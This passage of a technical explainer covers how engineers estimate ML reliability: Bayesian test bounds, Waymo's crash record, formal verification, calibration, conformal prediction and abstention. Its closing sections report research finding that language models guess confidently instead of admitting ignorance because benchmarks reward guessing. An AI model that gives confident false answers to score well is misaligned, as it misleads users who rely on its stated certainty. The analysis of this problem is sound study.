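Engineers have developed several ways to get more out of a limited number of tests. One is conservative Bayesian inference, to which both Littlewood and Strigini later contributed. It lets an assessor use a prior belief without pretending to know more than they do. Suppose an assessor can defend only one statement before testing, which is that they are 90% sure the failure probability is at most 0.0001. Many distributions fit that statement. The method takes the least favourable one for the claim that $p$ is below 0.001. It puts the 90% at exactly 0.0001 and the other 10% just above 0.001. After $n$ trials without failure,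 Bayes' rule gives the odds that the system meets the limit as

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\left(\frac{1-0.0001}{1-0.001}\right)^n.$$

An assessor who starts at a probability of 90% needs 830 trials instead of 2,995 to reach 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. Starting at 50%, the assessor needs 3,270 trials, which is more than 2,995.

The saving depends entirely on the evidence for the 90%. For conventional software, that evidence might be the record of similar products built by the same process. For a neural network, it could be the record of earlier versions, but this is a weaker guide because models with equal test scores can behave differently in use. The method also doesn't make very low failure rates practical to demonstrate. An assessor who is 90% sure that a system fails less than once in ten billion hours still needs 830 million hours without failure to reach 95% confidence in a limit of one per billion.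 A good prior reduces the testing needed by a factor of three or four, but the NASA problem requires a reduction by a factor of many thousands.

Accelerated testing makes failures appear sooner. Pan and colleagues list three forms of it for machine learning: running more task cycles, feeding in corrupted or hostile data, and imposing hard conditions such as bad weather or faulty tools. Running more cycles works best for systems that make few decisions. Butler and Finelli calculate that, at a tenth of a second per test, a system with ten inputs a second would need 1.14 million years of testing to meet the flight requirement, while one with a single input a day would need only 1.3 years. To finish in 1.3 years, a tester would have to produce and check about 420 million inputs. Nearly all of them would be artificial, because a system with one input a day collects only 365 real ones a year.

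Testing a network in harder conditions, such as dense fog, does not produce a failure rate for ordinary traffic, because no law converts one error rate into the other. When engineers heat a component to age it faster, by contrast, they can often use a physical law to convert hours at high temperature into years at a normal one. Testing in fog is still useful for finding weaknesses and for checking that the system detects them and recovers, which is why Pan and colleagues recommend it.

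Simulation of rare events can produce one. Instead of drawing inputs $x$ with their natural frequency $p(x)$, the engineer draws them from another distribution $q(x)$ that contains many more dangerous situations, and corrects each result for the difference:

$$\text{failure rate} \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} f(x_j)\,\frac{p(x_j)}{q(x_j)},$$

where $f(x)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, as before. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van on one trip in 100,000, and the car fails to stop in 2% of those cases. On ordinary trips an engineer would see one such failure in five million. A thousand simulated trips that all contain the child and the van would show about 20 failures, and dividing the 2% by 100,000 gives the right rate.

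This method assumes that the simulated car fails when the real one would, and that the engineer knows how often children run out from behind vans. If the estimate of that frequency is five times too low, so is the calculated failure rate. The calculated rate also leaves out any situation that nobody thought to put into the simulator, however often the real car fails in it.

### What a model update does to earlier evidence

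Even a thousand failure-free trials of one version of a model don't establish that a retrained version is reliable. A change to a conventional program is often confined to one place, and engineers can trace which functions it affects, but retraining can alter all of a network's parameters at once. The retrained network may improve on the cases that prompted the update and get worse on others.

A team can keep some of its old evidence by measuring how much the behaviour has changed. The new model can fail where the old one succeeded only if their outputs differ. If $d$ is the probability that they differ on an input from use, then

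$$p_{\text{new}} \le p_{\text{old}} + d.$$

The team can estimate $d$ by running both models on recorded inputs, without knowing the right answers. If 2,995 independent inputs produce no difference, $d$ is below 0.001 with 95% confidence. An update that matters will usually change a larger share of outputs. If the outputs differ on 2% of inputs, the formula alone gives an upper bound of just over 2% on the failure probability, even if every change was an improvement. The team then has to check outputs against the right answers, but only for the inputs on which the models disagree.

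This works for a model that reads scans but less well for one that drives a car, because the recording shows what happened after the old software acted. If the new software had been driving and had braked a second earlier, the rest of the scene would have gone differently.

### How many miles would it take?

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the failure-free bound to driving in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover that distance without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years. Estimating a death rate of this size to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles.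 Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, takes the paper as an argument that the public will need measures other than side-by-side comparisons.

At an average of 25 miles an hour, human drivers have a little under three deaths per ten million hours of driving. That is just above the rate below which Butler and Finelli thought testing hopeless, while the rate for aircraft controls is far below it. Operating records can therefore settle the question for cars in principle, provided that a company runs a very large fleet and starts operating it before knowing the answer.

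### Why counts need exposure and a correction for clustering

An operating record begins as a list of events. To turn it into a rate, an analyst needs the exposure, meaning how much the system was used, as with the California disengagement counts that ranked Waymo and Zoox differently once Pan and colleagues divided by mileage. The next step is to ask whether a rate is falling. For each company, they modelled the number of disengagements in month $t$ as

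$$N_t \sim \text{Poisson}\big(e^{\alpha + \beta t}\,x_t\big),$$

where $x_t$ is the month's mileage and $\beta$ is the monthly change in the logarithm of the rate. A negative $\beta$ means that the cars are improving.

A Poisson model assumes that events occur independently, but disengagements may cluster, because one faulty software release or road closure can cause a dozen in the same month. The analyst can detect such clustering by comparing the scatter of the monthly counts around the fitted line with the scatter expected if events were independent. For Waymo, the ratio of observed to expected scatter was 2.03, so its 224 disengagements carry roughly as much information as 110 independent ones. The analyst must therefore multiply the uncertainty in $\beta$ by the square root of this ratio.

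Waymo's rate appears to fall by about 2% a month before the correction ($\beta = -0.021$, standard error 0.011). The correction raises the standard error to 0.016, and the trend can no longer be distinguished from no change. Cruise's rate fell by 7% a month and Pony AI's by 14%, and both trends can still be distinguished from no change after the correction. For Waymo, Pan and colleagues conclude that the honest course was to keep monitoring and not to report progress. Their correction allows for clustering but doesn't explain it, and a change in the routes or in the cars in the fleet could produce the same scatter.

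The same problem affects any test set with repeated measurements. Ten scans of one patient, or ten requests from one customer, usually contain less information than ten unrelated cases.

### Waymo's record

Waymo now has the kind of operating record that was hypothetical when Kalra and Paddock wrote. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with a human benchmark, the number of crashes that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

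Waymo builds the benchmark from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of fault. It also raises the injury figure for human drivers, on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. The counts in this table follow from the differences that Waymo publishes.

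| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 440 | about 80 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |
| Death | not reported separately | not reported separately | – |

The differences are large enough that considerable errors in the method would not erase them. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Even the figure for serious injuries, which rests on only three crashes, is fairly secure. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be as high as nine such crashes over this mileage, which would still be 85% below the human benchmark. Most of the benefit comes at intersections, where injury crashes are down 96%. Rear-end crashes are down only 48% and account for about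 half of the remaining injury crashes.

An independent check that handled unreported crashes differently supports the overall finding. For *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 736 crashes involving driverless cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo had 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. Its rate was 68% below that of human drivers in the same regions (95% interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

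The same data are thin in places. Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 1.19 times the human one, but the interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69, so its cars could be much safer for cyclists than human drivers or much more dangerous. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an overall crash rate that was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where there were few miles. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90% reduction in injury crashes. The two San Francisco figures measure different kinds of crash and use different benchmarks. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets where its cars drive, while the IIHS comparison covers a wider region that includes Oakland.

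### What critics object to

Several objections concern which human drivers the car is compared with. The benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues consider this comparison legitimate because it reflects how people actually drive, but they point out that beating the benchmark does not make a car "safe".

The human benchmark also includes old cars. Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, notes that Waymo's cars are much newer than the average American car, which is about 12 years old, and that newer cars are safer whoever drives them. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports a stronger objection from critics, who say the figures mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo cites a study it carried out with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 86%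 fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles than human drivers in recent models. This answers much of the objection, though the study is partly the company's own. Emergency braking also seems unlikely to explain a 96% reduction at intersections.

Empty cars account for part of the difference in injuries. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that IIHS counted, 31 involved an empty car. Waymo replies that the reduction in airbag deployments, which do not depend on whether anyone is in its car, is about as large as the reduction in injuries. This suggests empty cars explain only a small part of the difference.

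A report by Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans makes the opposite claim about severe crashes. According to the newsletter Changing Lanes, it found that Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers, although Waymo had fewer injury crashes overall. Professional drivers are a more demanding benchmark than the general public, and a sensible one for a taxi service. But a single incident makes up a third of the evidence. If there were only three crashes, the ratio could be anything from about 0.3 to 4.4, which says little about whether Waymo's rate is higher or lower.

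Nobody can do the same analysis for Waymo's competitors because US law requires them to report crashes but not miles driven. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) says this leaves no common yardstick for the companies' safety claims.

### What the record cannot yet say about deaths

Waymo's mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure applies only to a record without deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car ran into stopped traffic in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another vehicle. Waymo was not at fault, but it counts crashes regardless of fault, as the human benchmark does. Including this crash raises the required mileage from 275 million to about 435 million.

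The choice of benchmark changes this number too. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles in Waymo's regions, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. That rate is twice Kalra and Paddock's, partly because it includes every vehicle in a crash and excludes freeways. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo's category of serious injury or death contains about three crashes, so at most three were fatal, unless police reports were missing when the company compiled the figures. If only one was fatal, drivers with the human rate would have that few 2% of the time. If all three were, the figure would be 15%, which is too high to show that Waymo's rate is lower. An outsider could look up the fatal crashes in the federal reports, but the conclusion would still depend on one or two events.

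Waymo says that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and offers a simulation as indirect evidence. Its engineers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. That is encouraging, but the sample contains only crashes that human drivers got into, so it can't reveal kinds of accident that human drivers rarely have. It would probably lack an event like the one in 2023, when a driverless car from Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

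The record also combines many versions of the software. Waymo defends this as normal in vehicle-safety research, and it is normal for studying whether the service has reduced crashes so far, but a regulator or passenger might want to know about the version on the road today. The latest update added 50 million miles. Even if one version had driven all of them without a fatal crash, human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of doing the same.

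### Formal proof

In formal verification, an engineer specifies a set of inputs and a property that the outputs must have, and a program tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the set, not just a sample. The set is usually infinite, so testing could not cover it.

A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show how this works. Its inputs are $x_1$ and $x_2$, and it computes

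$$h_1 = \max(0,\,x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\,x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2.$$

The engineer wants to prove that $y$ stays positive when $x_1$ is within 0.1 of 1 and $x_2$ is within 0.1 of 0.5. Then $x_1$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and $x_2$ between 0.4 and 0.6. Adding the two lower ends, and then the two upper ends, shows that $h_1$ lies between 1.3 and 1.7. In the same way, $h_2$ lies between 0.3 and 0.7. So $y$ is at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6, which proves that it stays positive. This technique is called bound propagation because the program carries bounds forward from layer to layer.

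If each input can instead vary by up to 0.3, the same steps put $h_1$ between 0.9 and 2.1 and $h_2$ between 0 and 1.1, so $y$ could be as low as −0.2. The proof fails, although the property is true, because the bounds combine the smallest $h_1$ with the largest $h_2$, and no single input produces both. The program can still prove that $y$ is positive by treating the two cases for $h_2$ separately. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, then $y = 2x_2$, which is at least 0.4. If $x_1 < x_2$, then $h_2 = 0$ and $y = x_1 + x_2$, which is at least 0.9.

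Each neuron whose output may or may not be zero can double the number of cases to check, so 50 such neurons could produce $2^{50}$ cases, about a quadrillion. Practical tools use tighter bounds and split cases only when necessary, but in the worst case the number of cases still grows exponentially with the number of such neurons.

The size of network that formal verification tools can handle depends heavily on the property to be proved. Researchers compare these tools each year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Its benchmarks include small aircraft collision avoidance networks with 300 neurons each and, since 2022, VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The properties for VGG-16 range from changes to a single pixel to slight changes in all 150,528 input values. A large network is manageable when the permitted change is so small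 that it leaves the state of only a few neurons uncertain, so the parameter count alone is a poor guide to what a tool has proved.

### What certified robustness guarantees

Proofs about image classifiers usually show that the classifier gives the same answer for every image within a distance $\epsilon$ of a given one. A classifier with such a proof is certifiably robust at that image. The proof, or certificate, holds against every attack within that distance, whereas the robust accuracy figures in the previous section can fall when someone invents a better attack.

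A certificate does not show that the network's answer is right, since a network can give the same wrong answer for every input the certificate covers. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and has a certificate for. Because that share comes from a sample, an engineer needs the same assumptions as for any other test to apply it to images in use, and the failure-free bound applies again.

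Randomised smoothing is a way to get certificates for networks that are too large for bound propagation. The system adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning answer has probability $p_A$ of more than one half, the answer cannot change within a distance of

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

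where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p_A = 0.9$, $R$ is 0.32, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. An attacker could change one colour value by 0.32, or all 150,528 of them by about a fifth of one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The system estimates $p_A$ from a sample of noisy copies, so the certificate carries a small probability of error. It also costs hundreds or thousands of runs of the network for each image, which is a lot for a moving car.

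### Why "there is a pedestrian" resists specification

The collision-avoidance networks are good candidates for proof because their inputs are quantities an engineer can use directly in a requirement: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. For example, an engineer can require the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a set value whenever the other aircraft is far away and much slower. A verification program then checks every combination of distance, angle and speed in that region.

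Nobody can write a formal requirement for recognising a pedestrian in terms of pixel values, so engineers instead require that small changes to a labelled photograph not change the system's answer. But if the pedestrian takes half a step to the left, thousands of pixels change by much more than any proof of this requirement allows. Proofs for a million photographs would together cover a negligible part of all the images that contain a pedestrian. They also don't cover kinds of pedestrian that are missing from the photographs.

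An engineer can instead define the inputs through a simulator. The engineer specifies ranges for a pedestrian's height, distance and lighting, then proves that the network detects the pedestrian in every image the simulator would render within those ranges. The proof covers positions and lighting that matter on the road, but it holds for real streets only as far as the simulator's images match the camera's, which the engineer has to establish by testing.

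Proof is more useful later in the system, where the quantities have physical meanings again. A team can prove that the car brakes whenever the detector reports an object within stopping distance. The team still needs tests and operating records to estimate how often the detector misses an object.

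## Can a model signal when it is likely to be wrong?

Tests and operating records show how often a system fails over many inputs, but not whether it will fail on the next one. If a model could flag its own likely errors, the system around it could slow down or ask a person in those cases and act on the rest. Most models produce a number that seems to provide this warning, and engineers have methods for checking and correcting it.

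### Noise in the data and lack of knowledge

A pedestrian detector can be unsure for different reasons. In thick fog, the pixels may fit a person and a post equally well, and training on more foggy images would not help tell them apart. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, or noise in the data. On a clear day, the detector may be unsure about a person in a wheelchair because it has seen few wheelchairs. This is epistemic uncertainty, or lack of knowledge, and more training images should reduce it. The National Academies committee wants engineers to separate the two because the first calls for better sensors or labels and the second for more data.

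A common way to separate them is to train several networks and see whether they disagree. If network $k$ of $K$ gives "pedestrian" the probability $p_k$, and the average is $\bar p$, then

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k) + \text{disagreement},$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Suppose ten networks all say 50%. The average entropy is 1 bit and the disagreement is zero, so the uncertainty is all noise. If five networks say 0% and five say 100%, $\bar p$ is still 50%, but each network is certain and the whole bit is disagreement, which counts as lack of knowledge.

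Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, show that researchers disagree even about this simple case. Under a rival definition, lack of knowledge depends on how many explanations the data still allow, so it is close to its minimum here because only two remain. Attempts to separate the two kinds of uncertainty also tend to fail in practice. In experiments that Kirchhof and colleagues review, estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so an engineer who uses both may learn little more than from one alone.

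*JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring an extra feature can reduce noise. A thermal camera, for example, might tell the person from the post in fog. Conversely, *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some gaps in knowledge remain after any amount of data from deployment but disappear after one observation of another kind. The bear classifier had this problem, because it needed a picture of a bear on grass. It is therefore useful for a team to ask which new measurement would resolve the uncertainty.

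### Calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence is the probability it gives to its own answer. The model is well calibrated if answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure this, engineers sort $n$ test cases into $M$ bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\big|,$$

where bin $m$ contains $n_m$ cases, with accuracy $\text{acc}_m$ and average confidence $\text{conf}_m$. Here is an invented example with 1,000 cases.

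| Confidence bin | Cases | Average confidence | Right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 400 | 97% | 376 (94%) | 3 points |
| 80–90% | 300 | 85% | 240 (80%) | 5 points |
| 70–80% | 200 | 75% | 130 (65%) | 10 points |
| 60–70% | 100 | 68% | 54 (54%) | 14 points |

The calibration error is 0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 14 = 6.1 points. The model is overconfident, especially where it is least sure. For high-risk uses, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) suggests also reporting the largest gap, which is 14 points here.

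The model gets 800 of the 1,000 cases right. If an engineer replaced its confidence scores with "80% confident" for every answer, the calibration error would fall to zero, but the scores would no longer help identify which answers are wrong. They would have lost their discrimination, the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, which here compares right answers with wrong ones instead of patients with and without sepsis, and counts ties as half. The original scores have an AUC of 73%, treating cases in the same bin as ties. The constant score has an AUC of 50%, the same as guessing. A supplier that quotes only a calibration error therefore omits discrimination, which a team most needs to know to catch mistakes.

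Guo and colleagues found that the networks of 2017 were much worse calibrated than older ones. On a set of photographs in 100 classes, a five-layer network had an average confidence close to its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but much too confident. Once a large network gets nearly all its training examples right, it can still lower the loss by becoming more confident about them. In one training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse.

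### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction is to make the model less confident by a fixed factor. A classifier computes a raw score $z_k$ for each class and converts the scores to probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the scores by a constant $T$ first:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Engineers choose the $T$ that makes the correct answers in a held-out set most probable. With two classes and raw scores of 4 and 1, the model is 95% confident at $T=1$ and 82% confident at $T=2$. Accuracy does not change, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out, because the larger score stays larger. With two classes, the order of the cases by confidence doesn't change either, so temperature scaling cannot improve discrimination.

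Guo and colleagues found this one-number correction surprisingly effective on most of their datasets. But one number cannot correct a model that is overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others. Suppose a detector is 90% confident on every image and right on 96% of day images and 84% of night images. If the test set is half day and half night, the detector looks perfectly calibrated and $T$ stays at 1, although its confidence is too low by day and too high at night.

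The held-out data must also resemble the data the model receives in use. The National Academies committee notes that calibration takes very little data and can continue during operation if the right answers arrive quickly. A car detects within seconds where a pedestrian went, but a hospital may wait weeks for a confirmed diagnosis.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. The common version, split conformal prediction, works with any trained model. A team that allows a 10% error rate can use it as follows.

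1. Set aside 499 labelled cases that the model did not train on.
2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores and take the 450th smallest as the cut-off.
4. For a new case, include in the set every answer whose score would be at or below the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.85, the set contains every answer that the model gives a probability of at least 15%. If a detector gives 62% to "pedestrian", 30% to "cyclist" and 8% to "bollard", the set contains "pedestrian" and "cyclist".

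The proof needs only a counting argument. The score of the new case's correct answer joins the 499 others to make 500. If the new case is of the same kind as the rest, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 500. It is therefore among the 450 smallest with probability 450/500, or 90%, and whenever it is, the set contains the correct answer. In general, with $n$ calibration cases and an error allowance of $\alpha$, the cut-off is the score with rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, and

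$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{the set contains the right answer}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The upper limit, 90.2% here, assumes no ties between scores. The lower limit holds however bad the model is. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains that a poor model still meets the guarantee but produces large, useless sets, such as one that is always right because it contains both "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian".

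The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the order of the 500 cases would not change their joint distribution. A new scanner or a change in the patients breaks this assumption because the newest case then differs systematically from the older ones.

### What the average guarantee leaves out

Even when exchangeability holds, the 90% is an average over all cases. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. If the sets always contain the right answer for group A and never for group B, the guarantee holds exactly. A team can calibrate each group separately if it knows the groups in advance and has enough cases in each. No method can give a useful guarantee for every individual case without further assumptions.

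The average is also over possible calibration sets, so a particular team's coverage can differ from it. With 499 cases, it will usually be between about 87% and 93%. Small error allowances need more data, because the rank of the cut-off cannot exceed the number of cases. An allowance of one in a thousand needs at least 999 cases. With fewer, the method has to include every possible answer.

Overall coverage can also mislead when a system acts only on sets that contain a single answer. Suppose 600 of 1,000 sets have one answer and 400 have several. If the larger sets always include the correct answer and the single answers are correct 500 times, overall coverage is 90%, as promised. But the system acts only on the single answers, and about 17% of those are wrong.

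### What conformal methods recover when data shift

A team can partly correct for distribution shift by reweighting the calibration cases. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a team that calibrates a model for MRI scans on equal numbers of infants and adults, then uses it where 5% of patients are infants. The team can count each infant's score 0.1 times and each adult's 1.9 times. This restores the guarantee only if the team knows the new proportions and the relation between scan and diagnosis has stayed the same. Reweighting also reduces precision, because the 499 reweighted cases provide only about as much information as 276 ordinary ones.

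When conditions drift in unknown ways, the team can give recent cases more weight. If $\tilde w_i$ is the normalised weight of calibration case $i$ and $\epsilon_i$ is the distance, from 0 to 1, between its distribution and today's, the coverage is at least

$$1-\alpha-2\sum_i \tilde w_i\,\epsilon_i.$$

With equal weights and a distance of 0.02 for every case, the guarantee falls from 90% to about 86%. Nobody knows the distances in practice, so the formula supports favouring recent data but doesn't give a number to rely on. In a test on weather forecasts, a version that used only recent data recovered quickly after an abrupt change, but Angelopoulos and Bates could not state a formal guarantee for it.

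### Novelty detection

A classifier divides 100% probability among the classes it was trained on, so it can assign a high probability to one of them even when an object belongs to none. Novelty detectors are designed to flag such objects by comparing the network's internal representation of an input with its representations of training examples.

Novelty detection works only if the network represents whatever makes the object new. Suppose a network has learned to tell cars from trucks by their length and height, and every vehicle in its training images was upright. Nothing in its training required it to represent which way up a vehicle is, so the novelty detector may fail to distinguish an overturned truck from any other truck. The National Academies committee says that such failures also affect networks trained without labels, because those networks capture only the variation present in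 their data. Training on more diverse data reduces the problem, but nobody can guarantee that the data vary in every way that will matter.

The conformal method can limit a novelty detector's false alarms. A team scores 499 ordinary inputs for strangeness and raises an alarm for any new input that scores above the 450th smallest, so on average at most 10% of ordinary inputs cause an alarm. The method does not guarantee a limit on how many novel inputs the detector misses. Angelopoulos and Bates used the same procedure to flag toxic online comments and caught 70% of them at a 10% false-alarm rate. If one input in every thousand were novel, a detector with those rates would raise about 140 false alarms for each true one.

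The miss rate is difficult to estimate because once engineers have collected examples of a novel object, they usually want to train on them, and then the object is no longer novel. The committee calls this paradoxical. Engineers can hold back some examples for testing, but the novel objects that the system encounters in use may still be different.

### Abstention

When a model's confidence is below a threshold, it abstains, and a person or another system handles the case. Raising the threshold lowers both the number of cases the model keeps and its error rate on them. The 1,000 cases in the calibration example give this curve.

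| Model answers if its confidence is at least | Share of cases handled | Error rate on those cases |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | 6.0% |
| 80% | 70% | 12.0% |
| 70% | 90% | 17.1% |
| 60% | 100% | 20.0% |

A team that can tolerate an error rate of 12% can automate 70% of the cases. To halve that rate, it must hand over another 30% of the cases. The shape of the curve depends on discrimination. Handing over a random half of the cases would leave the error rate at 20% with the constant score of 80%. With perfect ranking, the model could handle 80% of the cases without error.

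The figures in the table are estimates from a sample, so the true error rates could be higher. With 24 errors in 400 cases, the true rate could be just over 8%. Angelopoulos and Bates therefore start from a strict threshold and lower it only as long as this pessimistic estimate stays within the limit. For a limit of 10%, the 90% threshold passes and the 80% threshold fails, so the model would keep 400 cases and hand over 600 to people. How well people can handle those 600, which include most of the hard cases, depends on how the surrounding system is designed.

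### Confidence signals in language models

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of its exact wording. This is a poor measure of whether the claim is true, because the model may divide its probability among many phrasings of the same claim. If it gives 40% to "Paris", 35% to "It's Paris" and 15% to "The capital is Paris", the total for Paris is 90%, but the most likely phrasing has only 40%.

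Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the only answers are the letters. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4 on such questions. The model was well calibrated after pretraining, in which it learned to predict text, and less so after reinforcement learning, which trained it to give answers that score well. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the loss used in pretraining, which penalises miscalibration, whereas later training optimises something else.

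Engineers can ask a model how sure it is without access to its probabilities. But the reply is also generated text, and nothing ensures that it reflects the chance that the answer is right. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave a wrong date on each of three attempts.

The three dates also differed from one another, which suggests a more useful signal. A team can ask the same question several times, group the answers by meaning and treat disagreement as a warning. This takes more computation and misses any error that the model repeats. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, so its most common answer was wrong. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, spelled out the letters and correctly counted one D.

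These examples show how each signal can fail but not how often, and newer models may behave differently. Engineers can also combine the signals. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025) presents scorers based on the model's probabilities, its outputs alone, another language model's evaluation, or mixtures of these. A team still has to calibrate any score on its own tasks.

### Does common scoring reward guessing?

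Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, argue that some false answers follow from the statistics of pretraining. For example, a model can't work out a stranger's birthday from a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the researchers expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining alone.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks discourage that answer. A model that knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly scores 76 on average if it guesses, but only 70 if it admits ignorance. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

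They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. At $t=0.9$, the penalty is 9 points. If a model has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score from answering is $p-9(1-p)$, which is positive only if $p$ is above 0.9. The guessing model, with 76 right answers and 24 wrong ones, would score 76 − 24 × 9 = −140, while the honest model would still score 70.

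Other researchers accept that the incentive exists but doubt that changing it would be enough. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes the incentive as amplifying errors that theoretical limits and flawed data would cause anyway. Kirchhof and colleagues likewise do not expect language models to stop making things up. Kalai and colleagues dispute the general claim that such errors are inevitable, replying that a system with a fixed database and a calculator could answer what it knows and decline everything else. That is correct, but such a system would make no errors because it would answer very few questions, which puts it at the far end of the abstention curve.

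Kirchhof and colleagues also find that a single measure of uncertainty is too limited for a conversation. If a request is ambiguous, the model should ask what the user meant. Kalai and colleagues concede that their three categories (right, wrong and "I don't know") are incomplete and don't distinguish serious errors from minor ones.

The argument establishes that guessing raises benchmark scores, but not how many false answers would disappear under different scoring. Developers can also already train models with rewards that differ from public benchmarks. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes training language models to reason about their uncertainty. One long-established rule deducts the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A model with a 20% chance of being right loses 0.16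 points on average if it states 20% confidence and 0.8 if it states 100%. Either kind of scoring helps only as far as the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Acting or handing over

A team can use a model's calibrated probability $p$ of being right to decide when the system should act and when a person should check the case. If an error costs 20 times as much as a check, the system should act only when $p$ is above 95%. The team then needs evidence that the model is calibrated near 95% on that kind of input, which a few hundred cases can provide. If an error costs a million times as much as a check, the threshold is 99.9999%, and confirming it would take about three million cases without an error. Confidence scores are therefore suited to frequent decisions with recoverable errors, such as sorting documents, but cannot by themselves justify an action that might kill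 someone.

A conformal set can be used to choose a decision that is acceptable for every answer in the set. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) shows that the coverage guarantee then applies to the decision as well. For example, if the set contains "pedestrian" and "cyclist", a car that brakes for both can act without identifying which is ahead. The guarantee is still an average over cases, and it no longer holds when the data shift.

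If a detector flags an input as novel, that is a good reason to hand the case over, but the lack of a flag is weak evidence that the input is familiar. Disagreement among a language model's answers to the same question can also be a reason to hand over. Unanimous answers justify acting only if the team has measured how often they are wrong on its own tasks, and the same applies to a model's stated confidence.

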